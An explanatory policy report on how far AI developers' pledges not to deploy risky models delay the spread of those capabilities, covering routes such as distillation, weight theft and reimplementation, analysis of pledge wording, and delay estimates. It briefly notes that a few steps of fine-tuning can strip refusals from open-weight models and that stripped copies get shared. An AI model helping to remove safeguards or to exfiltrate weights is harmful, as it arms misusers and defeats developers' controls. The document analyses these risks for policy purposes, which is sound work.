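# How Much Developers' Non-Deployment Pledges Limit the Spread of Risky AI Capabilities

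## What a non-deployment pledge is and how an AI capability spreads

A non-deployment pledge is an AI developer's public promise not to release some capability, as a product or in any other way. The promise may last forever, for a time, or until the developer meets some condition. In September 2026, Google made an open-ended pledge to withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public "for now", according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

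Suppose a laboratory trains a model that is very good at finding exploitable flaws in software, publishes a paper explaining the method, and then announces that it will not sell the model to anyone. People who would have bought it have to do without. But a rival laboratory can use the paper to build its own version, and an intelligence service may already have been working on one. A petty fraudster who cannot train a model has to wait until somebody else offers one. So the pledge stops only some people, and for different lengths of time. How much it achieves depends on how the capability would otherwise reach each of them. The spread of a capability from those who have it to those who do not is usually called diffusion.

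### Building, using, publishing and selling

A developer makes at least four separate decisions about a dangerous capability: whether to build a model that has it, whether to use that model inside the company, whether to publish how it works, and whether to offer it to customers. A promise not to sell the model covers only the decision about customers.

Some company safety policies separate the decision to release a model from the decision to develop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises Meta's policy, under which the company does not release a model of "high" risk but stops development only if the risk is "critical". A "high" risk model can therefore still be built, and its capabilities could spread if someone stole it.

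A developer can keep its pledge not to deploy a model and still use that model internally to reach the next one sooner. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal use as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They note that staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards than the public ones, including "helpful-only" models trained to comply with any request. They also argue that internal use feeds into everything the company later sells, since staff use these models to write code and design experiments for the next generation. Outsiders have little means of checking internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) observes that the public learns what an externally deployed model can do at about the time of its launch, but that it is unclear whether companies assess their internal models in the same way.

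Publication is probably the most important way AI capabilities spread. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, points out that scientists in this field, unusually, build the things they study and then post them online so that colleagues can check the results. Other people can use them too. Once a paper is out, its authors have no right to stop anyone from using its ideas unless they have something like a patent. Regulation, where it exists, usually covers the sale or use of a technology, not the sharing of research. A company can therefore keep a pledge not to sell a system even after publishing most of what a capable rival needs to build one.

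### What can leave a laboratory

An artefact is anything from AI research that one party can pass to another, such as a paper, code, a dataset or a trained model. Artefacts differ in how much work the recipient still has to do. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. To judge who could rebuild a capability, it helps to start with a laboratory that reveals only that the capability exists.

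A competitor who learns only that a capability is possible still has to supply the idea, staff, data, computing power and money, but now knows that the effort can pay off. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022, examined nine models similar to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. It found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities was the factor that most sped up the spread of such models, ahead of donated computing power and free training software. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and machines, but they seem not to have realised how useful such models would be. A pledge can therefore help competitors, because a developer that promises to withhold a capability also reveals that the capability exists.

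A paper also gives readers the method, so they no longer need to have the idea, but they still have to write the code, assemble the data, pay for the computing and get the training to work. Much of that last step relies on tacit knowledge, practical skill that a written description does not convey, such as how to recognise that a training run is going wrong and what to change. Rethink Priorities estimated that in 2022 a team building a GPT-3-like model needed at least two years of collective experience in training very large language models, and that computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with a range from 3 to 81. AI models now write and debug a good deal of code, so a team probably needs less skill today.

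With the code and data as well, the recipient can skip most of the programming and data collection, but still has to pay for computing and needs people who can run training at scale. How much the data are worth depends on the field. Rethink Priorities estimated that total computing for GPT-3 had cost roughly 31 times as much as producing the raw text, so a free copy of the text would have saved a rival little money. The saving could be much larger in fields where data come from slow laboratory measurements. Solaiman counts even configuration settings and training logs among the components that make a model easier to replicate.

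Hosted access is the use of a model on its developer's own servers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes it as a controlled, arm's-length interaction with a tool, in contrast to handing the software over. The user needs little more than an account and the fee, and the developer can monitor, limit or end the use. Hosted access is hard to rank against other ways a capability spreads, because it supplies the finished capability at once, which code and data do not, but a user who loses the account keeps only the outputs collected so far.

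A laboratory gives away the most when it releases a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, define an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. They stress that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The model's built-in refusals offer little protection, because a few steps of further training are often enough to remove them.

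Anyone who has a model's weights still needs computers to run it, and the largest models need far more than a home computer. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Running a model is still far cheaper than developing one. Rethink Priorities estimated that the computing for the largest viable deployment of a GPT-3-like model would cost about a fifth as much as the computing to develop it. A small deployment would cost almost nothing by comparison. One strong computer-science graduate with three months to prepare could run BLOOM, a downloadable model of that class, for a day on about $240 of rented computing and generate 150 million words of English.

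### The routes by which others catch up

A group that lacks an AI capability can get it in several ways, and a developer's promise not to sell it affects some of those ways much more than others.

- Independent development: the group works the method out for itself from what is generally known. The pledge has no hold on this at all.
- Reimplementation: the group rebuilds a method from its published description, without the authors' code. Here the decision to publish matters and the decision about sales does not.
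- Distillation: the group trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's, so that the new model takes over some of the abilities of the old one. This takes a large supply of outputs, so a developer that refuses all hosted access largely closes the route.
- Leak or theft: an insider passes the weights or code on, or an outsider breaks in and copies them. With fewer users there are fewer places for a leak to start, but the weights still exist and are still worth stealing.
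- Another developer's release: somebody else sells an equivalent, or posts one online for anyone to download.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical treatment of release decisions, uses much the same list of routes and adds access bought through intermediaries. In Commey's model, a group obtains the capability through whichever route succeeds first, so closing one route achieves little if another is quick. An adequate substitute for the original also counts, meaning a system good enough for the use that causes concern, even if it is worse overall. Adequacy depends on the task, since a system can replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a break-in unaided.

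In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should set aside the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This makes sense as a rule for setting norms, since laboratories that all expect the others to publish will all publish. But measuring what one developer's pledge achieved requires counting a rival's release, whatever one thinks of the reasoning behind it.

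Spread by one route can also lead to spread by another. A competent team may rebuild a method from the paper and post the weights, after which nobody else needs to rebuild it. Tse and colleagues describe something similar with open-weight models, where most users could not remove a model's safeguards but don't need to if one professional team does it and uploads the result. Commey's equations leave this out because they treat each group's wait as independent of the others' and rule out shocks that hit several groups at once, such as a public release of weights. Weaker groups may therefore face long waits that all end at the same time when weights are released.

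### Whom a pledge delays

The people a pledge might delay fall roughly into rival laboratories, states, organised criminals, casual misusers and defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between groups by whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication most helps those who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it depends on what is published. A deep insight helps very capable groups that had not quite reached it themselves. Code helps less capable groups, since experts could have rewritten it from the paper. Weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. By the same reasoning, a refusal to sell delays people who could have used the product and have no other way to get something like it.

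Rival laboratories mostly don't fit that description. They have staff and computers, and a paper gives them whatever else they were missing. If anything, a developer's refusal to sell the capability leaves the market open to them.

The best-equipped states can develop a capability themselves or steal it, while others depend on what is for sale. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against concluding from the most capable attackers alone that withholding a capability is pointless, because many would-be wrongdoers have far less access to talent and computing power.

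Organised criminals are harder to classify. Commey groups them with state agencies and well-funded competitors, as actors who may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through a middleman. That seems right for some gangs but seems to overstate what others can do. A group with money but no researchers can pay for stolen accounts or run downloaded weights, but it is unlikely to rebuild a method from a paper.

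A pledge does most to hold back casual misusers, people who would do harm if it were easy but won't go to much trouble. In Commey's analysis, they have almost no chance of finding a substitute while access is restricted, so a public release gives them nearly the full benefit of the capability. The pledge delays them until someone else puts the capability into a form they can use.

The sources differ on who the defenders are. Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind large technology companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and would be among the most likely to discover a relevant insight themselves. Commey has in mind scattered software maintainers and small organisations with few ways to obtain the capability on their own. Both kinds exist, and which matters more depends on the capability. A platform company can screen out machine-written spam for all its users, but thousands of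 separate maintainers have to fix flaws in their own code. When defenders are scattered, a pledge can hold them back for longer than the attackers it was meant to stop. In Commey's model, this happens whenever sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. That alone doesn't justify releasing the model, because release would also arm casual misusers and nobody could reverse it.

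## Reading a pledge: what it withholds, from whom and for how long

Small differences in a pledge's wording determine who has to wait and for how long. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced a delay to its next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had pushed back the model's training by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company that postpones only general release can still use the new model itself and offer it to chosen customers, whereas one that postpones training has no new model to use, sell or lose to thieves in the meantime.

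Seven things in the text of a pledge are worth checking:

- Capability: a promise about one named model does not cover its successor, or a rival product from the same company with the same skill.
- Form of release: a promise may cover sale, publication of the method or weights, internal use, or only some of these.
- Users: a refusal to sell to the public may still let in partners, governments and staff.
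- End: some pledges run to a date, some until the company meets a condition, and many have neither.
- Exceptions: a company may promise to stop "or" to do something easier.
- Verification: somebody has to decide whether the company has met the condition, and that is usually the company.
- Rivals: some developers reserve the right to loosen a promise if a competitor releases first.

Anthropic's November delay has a minimum length, which many pledges lack, but the company alone decides whether to extend it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could do so "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

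### Statements of "no plans to release"

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than anything it sold. "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally," the company wrote in its risk report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The statement covers only the external release of one model, and "currently" leaves the company free to release it later. The decision doesn't seem to have been a safety measure, since Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release and that Model 2 was one of these. Its staff used the model heavily for coding, multi-step tasks and generating data, some of which may well help to train models that Anthropic does sell.

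A statement like this is closer to a forecast than a pledge, since a company that later releases the model has not broken a promise. Researchers who attach the same statement to a paper withhold even less, because the method is already public.

### Chosen partners and delayed weights

A developer can also limit a model to selected users. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills that it did not intend to offer to the general public. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic later released the similarly advanced Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that block some high-risk answers. The pledge covered only Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could release Fable 5 without breaking it. How much risky capability the public gained depends on how well the safeguards work.

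In a limited release, it matters how many people at each partner have an account and how the developer picks the partners. Large companies are easier to identify and vet than scattered software maintainers.

A developer of open-weight models can also sell hosted access immediately and publish the weights later, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. This delays only people who need their own copy, such as those who want to remove the safeguards or who expect the developer to ban them. Everyone else can use the model from the first day, and competitors can start distilling it. The end date matters more here than in any other kind of pledge because releasing the weights is irreversible. A fixed date gives defenders a known period to prepare. A promise to publish "when ready" does not, but it lets the developer wait if the preparations go badly.

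### Promises with a condition

Many large developers now make their promises conditional. Under these "if-then commitments," as the Carnegie Endowment calls them, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs more time. People who disagree about how soon such capabilities will arrive can still accept this kind of promise, because it requires little of the company until a model comes close to having the capability.

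In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. As written, this goes further than a refusal to sell because it also covers development. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, and the commitments are voluntary.

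The original signatories had planned to have their policies ready for a summit in France in February 2025. Twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development, while Cohere's included neither.

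Even a policy with a halting condition may let the company comply without stopping anything. In an early version of its framework, which the Carnegie Endowment quotes, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main capability levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and it also requires safeguards during development for a "Critical" capability. The framework seems to affect the company's decisions. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

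### What happens if a rival releases first

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk non-profit. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

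How much protection the clause removes depends on the rival's system. If that system is an adequate substitute and the same people can get it, OpenAI's promise no longer limits what they can do, and relaxing it sacrifices little protection. But a rival's model may be "high-risk" and still be worse at the task in question, or available to fewer people. OpenAI would then be using that model to justify giving people capabilities they didn't already have. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself makes the assessment, when it has a commercial reason to find that little has changed.

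A rival's release can also affect a pledge, depending on how the company defines danger, and the definitions METR collected differ. Meta bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a natural reading, a model stops being unique once a competitor offers the same help, so Meta's promise could lapse without any change to its text. OpenAI measures help with known biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. A competitor's release doesn't change those baselines, so a model that counts as dangerous today will still count as dangerous next year. This makes the promise firmer, but the company may end up withholding something that anyone can get elsewhere.

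### How the promises have held

Companies have a mixed record of keeping their promises. Before the Seoul summit, four major developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit to open their models to testing before release. In late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

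*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about the eight commitments that companies had made to the US government from 2023. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was just over half. For the commitment to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These low scores show that outsiders had little way of knowing how secure the weights were, which is a problem for any pledge that relies on keeping the weights secret. They don't show that the weights were easy to steal, because a company with excellent security would also score zero if it kept the details private.

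Firm wording hasn't protected promises from withdrawal. In 2018 Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it removed the list from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited a global competition for AI leadership in a more complicated geopolitical landscape, and argued that democracies should lead. The original promise had no end date and no exception for competitors. Google could drop it anyway, because nobody outside the company had the power to hold Google to it. (Promises about face recognition have a longer and more varied history.)

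### Anthropic's rewrite of its central promise

Anthropic's change of policy in 2026 matters more for this subject, because the company had promised to withhold models until they were safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version, from 2023, set out capability levels with required safeguards for each, and that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

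On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are mostly in the industry part, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still contains a narrower promise to delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant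 lead". If instead every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs.

In the appendix, Anthropic does not commit to delaying when a careless competitor is close behind. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that is much weaker than its old commitment. A close race with an unsafe rival is also likely, and may be the situation in which outsiders would most want to know what the company will do.

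The condition has changed too. In February a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. By July the test was whether AI research had doubled the overall rate of progress, or whether Anthropic expected it to, in a way likely to lead to still faster progress. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would also count. Under the July wording, steady progress does not meet the doubling test even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". That seems a fair reason, but a company that can redefine the condition as it gets closer to meeting it has considerable control over when its promise takes effect.

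Outside reviewers limit that control somewhat. The policy provides for them to see a nearly unredacted risk report and publish their disagreements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether it had done so. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after the review, based on what it expected from future models. The review gave outsiders a second opinion, but METR cannot order a delay. Under the policy's February version, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision, and the board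 and an oversight trust must also approve if the company's case relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose.

### Whether restraint by one company achieves anything

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the end. Governments had been slow to act. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

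Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing the company to build better filters against biological and chemical misuse, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

Anthropic also justified the rewrite by arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the responsible ones lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME magazine unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Google DeepMind's chief executive had voiced similar concerns. According to an analysis from Fudan University, an Anthropic report drew the same conclusion about a pause by a single laboratory and instead proposed a verified pause by leading laboratories in several countries.

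This argument is stronger against a pause in development than against a refusal to deploy. A company that stops training falls behind, while one that trains a model but doesn't sell it loses revenue and can still use the model for research, including safety research. Anthropic also gave up its promise before events forced it to. In its February policy, it acknowledges that the situation described there "has not yet arisen".

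Critics add that Anthropic is one of the companies setting the pace. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and that some argue it has pushed the whole industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) responds that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, partly because they compete for the same recruits. He calls this a race to the top, and argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company racing to the front induces others to race as well, which is a bad bargain if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Mowshowitz also notes that Amodei concedes a company can set an example without being in the lead.

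The November delay is some evidence against the view that a company cannot afford to hold back alone. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost, and six weeks may be too short for competitors to take many customers. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable, and wants laws that slow every developer down. He has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version by itself.

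## Estimating how much delay a pledge adds

Whether one company's restraint achieves anything depends on how soon other people would get the capability anyway. The added delay is how much later a particular group gets the capability than it would have without the pledge, and it has to be estimated separately for each group.

An estimate takes six steps:

1. Name the harmful use. "Cybercrime" is too vague, because breaking into a bank and writing scam emails call for different abilities.
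2. Name the group that might do it.
3. Decide what would be an adequate substitute for that group and that use.
4. List the routes by which the group could get one, and give each route a rate, meaning the chance per year that it succeeds.
5. Add the rates. One divided by the total is the expected wait under the pledge.
6. Work out the expected wait without the pledge, and subtract it.

A rate of 0.5 a year means an average wait of two years, and a rate of 4 means three months. In Commey's model, the quickest route determines the wait, so the combined rate is the sum of the routes' rates if the routes are independent and their rates are constant. If one route has a rate of 2 and another 0.1, closing the slow one lengthens the expected wait by about nine days.

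### An invented example

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding exploitable flaws in software, and promises never to sell it. The group of concern is the intelligence service of a medium-sized country, which wants to break into foreign companies. An adequate substitute is any system that finds usable flaws in common business software at a price the service can afford. The service could develop one independently at a rate of 0.5 a year, or get the developer's model through a leak at a rate of 0.1 a year. These rates and those in the table are invented.

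| What the developer has made public | Total rate per year | Expected wait | Chance of a substitute within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 20 months | 26% |
| A paper | 0.6 + 1.4 = 2.0 | 6 months | 63% |
| A paper and code | 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.0 | 3 months | 86% |
| Weights | Immediate | None, for anyone able to run them | 100% |

If the service would otherwise have bought the product on launch day, the average delay the pledge adds equals the expected wait for a substitute. The same pledge not to sell then adds an average of 20 months if nothing is public, 3 months if the code is public, and no delay once the weights are public. With nothing public, half of such services would have a substitute within 14 months, but one in ten would still be waiting after almost four years.

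Even without a pledge, the product often would not have gone on sale immediately. If preparing a launch would have taken six more months, the service might find a substitute in that time, and the pledge would then add no delay. This possibility reduces the added delay from 20 months to about 15 if nothing is public, and from 3 months to less than two weeks if the code is public.

An end date also limits the delay. Under a one-year pledge, the delay lasts until a substitute appears or the year ends, whichever comes first. On average, that is about nine months if nothing is public and just under three if the code is public. The longer a pledge lasts, the more of its later months add no delay, because people already have a substitute.

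### Where the rates come from

The delay is easy to calculate once the rates are known, but they are hard to find. Commey lists six quantities that are needed for a release decision and that nobody has measured, including how long it takes sophisticated attackers to get an adequate substitute by any route, and how long it takes defenders.

The usual approach is to look at how long similar groups took in the past, but counting only those that succeeded overstates the success rate. Suppose five teams tried to rebuild a published model (again, an invented case). Three managed it, after 6, 9 and 15 months, and two were still trying after 24. The three successful teams took 10 months on average, which suggests a rate of 1.2 successes a year. But all five teams spent a total of 78 months trying, which works out to one success per 26 months, or about 0.46 a year. Histories of AI models are prone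 to this error because abandoned copies rarely get the publicity that successful ones do.

Release dates alone can also give the wrong delay, because a given group may not be able to use a comparable model as soon as it comes out. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips, as Commey points out. A small hospital could download the model and still be unable to run it. A group that can run the model needs more time to build an attack or a defence with it.

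A range reflects this uncertainty better than a single figure. If the true rate in the example could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.2 a year, the expected wait is between 10 and 40 months.

### Attackers and defenders

Commey finds that withholding a capability can delay defenders longer than attackers. Commey compares how long each side has the capability while the developer withholds it, giving later years less weight. If a group acquires the capability at rate λ and the discount rate is ρ, its discounted time with the capability is λ ÷ (ρ(λ + ρ)). This time rises with λ, so attackers have more of it than defenders exactly when their acquisition rate is higher.

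In Commey's illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 a year and scattered defenders 0.70, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. Because individual waits vary by chance, the defenders would still have the shorter wait 42% of the time.

Even if attackers find substitutes for a withheld model sooner than defenders do, that alone is not a reason to release it, because comparing their speeds leaves out casual misusers and how useful the capability is to each side. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers. After a year, releasing the model would still have added slightly more to attackers' expected capability than to defenders'.

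Commey also ranked four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Keeping the model under the developer's control came out best in 18.3% of them. That share fell from 25.3% where attackers were slowest to find substitutes to 12.9% where they were fastest. The severity of casual misuse made a larger difference, with the share rising from 2.5% where such misuse was mildest to 38.2% where it was worst. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities. Wider ranges raised the overall share to 32.3%, and narrower ones lowered it to 7.7%.

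A pledge adds no delay for a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the capability then leaves defenders worse off without weakening that state, and Commey considers it justified only if the casual misuse and permanent losses it prevents outweigh the lost defence.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, modelled attackers and defenders racing over the same software flaws with AI tools whose release a laboratory controls. Defenders did better when their tools were ahead of the attackers' tools. Giving both sides a better model at once did not help the defenders and could hurt them, since an attacker needs only a working exploit while a defender has to write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it. A complete embargo opened no gap either, because it kept both sides on the previous generation of models. But that holds only if neither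 side can find a substitute elsewhere. If Commey is right that the two sides find them at different speeds, an embargo does open a gap over time, and it favours the faster side. (Both papers also consider giving defenders the model first, which helps only if they can put it to use quickly.)

### Who gains most from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of groups that can apply a published result but couldn't find it unaided. The table below uses invented figures to show the effect on three groups. The middle row is the intelligence service from the earlier example.

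| Group | Rate per year without the paper | Rate with the paper | Chance within a year without it | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading rival laboratory | 3.0 | 6.0 | 95% | Over 99% |
| Medium-sized intelligence service | 0.6 | 2.0 | 45% | 86% |
| Small criminal gang | 0.05 | 0.06 | 5% | 6% |

The gang's expected wait falls from 20 years to under 17. This is the largest drop of the three but the least meaningful, because the rates will have changed long before then. For groups with very low rates, the chance of success by a fixed date is a better measure than the average wait.

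Shevlane and Dafoe also describe two extreme cases in which the zone is wider. In the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so publishing it helps even highly capable groups. In the "script kiddie" case, named after slang for attackers who run other people's programs, the published code takes so little skill to use that almost anyone gains. The zone can also move after publication. A gang would struggle to use a paper without code, but Shevlane and Dafoe note that such papers often lead other people to build tools that are easier to use, so the gang's rate in the table would probably not stay at 0.06.

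A developer that publishes its method but refuses to sell the product has already given the intelligence service most of what it lacked.

### When several developers have the capability

Once several developers have the same capability, any of them can release it whatever the others decide. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this makes release too likely even if every developer means well. In their model, several agents can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous result. Each agent estimates the action's value to society, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Whether anyone acts therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate. If the action is harmful and each of N agents independently has a chance p of judging it beneficial, the chance that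 at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten developers have a capability and each is 10% likely to release it, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If one of the ten pledges not to release it and keeps the pledge, the chance falls only to 61%. With two developers, the chance is 19%, and a kept pledge by one of them cuts it to 10%. A pledge therefore reduces the chance of release most when few other developers have the capability.

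The hydrogen bomb is one of the paper's historical examples. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep this secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than good.

The 65% figure assumes that the ten developers make their mistakes independently. AI developers read the same research, hire from one another and often use the same tests, so they will tend to misjudge the same things. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance of a release would be 10%, so with partly shared mistakes it is presumably between 10% and 65%. The model also leaves out self-interest, which would raise the chance, because a company that expects to profit from a release needs less convincing that it is harmless. The profit motive is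 probably stronger for companies that are behind. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, an economic model from 2025, a firm has more reason to keep its model closed when it has a larger lead in quality over the open alternatives. If so, the leader's pledge would rule out a release by the company that was already least likely to publish the weights.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies for the unilateralist's curse. Developers could share their evidence or vote on the decision. If they can't communicate, each could ask what the release would be worth if everyone else had judged it a bad idea, and require a more favourable estimate before acting. In their example, the required estimate nearly doubles when the number of agents rises from two to four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people often assume the curse afflicts any group of agents,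 however they reason. Agents who allow for the curse suffer much less from it, but to do so each developer must know roughly how many others have the capability, which is hard if they keep their models secret.

Bostrom and colleagues also concede that people who defied their peers have sometimes done a lot of good, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers. Their formula gives the chance that somebody acts, but it can't be used to determine whether the action is harmful.

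### Where the assumptions fail

Commey's sum assumes that routes are independent, that rates are constant, and that any system is either an adequate substitute or no substitute at all. None of these assumptions is quite true, and some of the resulting errors raise the estimate while others lower it.

Routes often share a bottleneck. The intelligence service needs computing power both to develop its own system and to rebuild one from a paper. If it can't get the chips for a year, neither route will succeed in six months, and adding the two routes' rates underestimates the wait. The rate for a single route also rarely stays constant. A team that starts from a paper has almost no chance of success in the first weeks, while it is still writing code, and a much better chance later. The change in rate matters most for short pledges such as Anthropic's six-week delay, since few teams could rebuild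 a large model from scratch in that time.

A single event can also end many groups' waits at once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between laboratories, including a case in which they all publish their findings immediately, so one laboratory's research brings the goal closer for everyone. A leak of model weights has the same effect, but more abruptly. An estimate of one group's expected wait can still be right if the rate used to calculate it includes the chance of a leak. But a leak can give ten groups the capability in the same week, whereas groups that find substitutes separately will do so over months or years, which gives defenders some warning.

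When a substitute only partly matches the withheld model, the estimated delay depends heavily on what counts as adequate. In June 2026 the Chinese security company 360 announced two AI tools to rival Anthropic's Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to chosen users. According to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, put the best Chinese models 20 to 30% behind the most capable Western ones. The company tried to make up the difference by combining models with automated tools and its own security expertise, and Zhou said the result had already flagged 3,432 vulnerabilities. That may well be adequate for finding flaws, but the count is little evidence of whether the tools can break into systems unaided. It makes sense to calculate the delay under both a lenient and a strict standard and compare the results.

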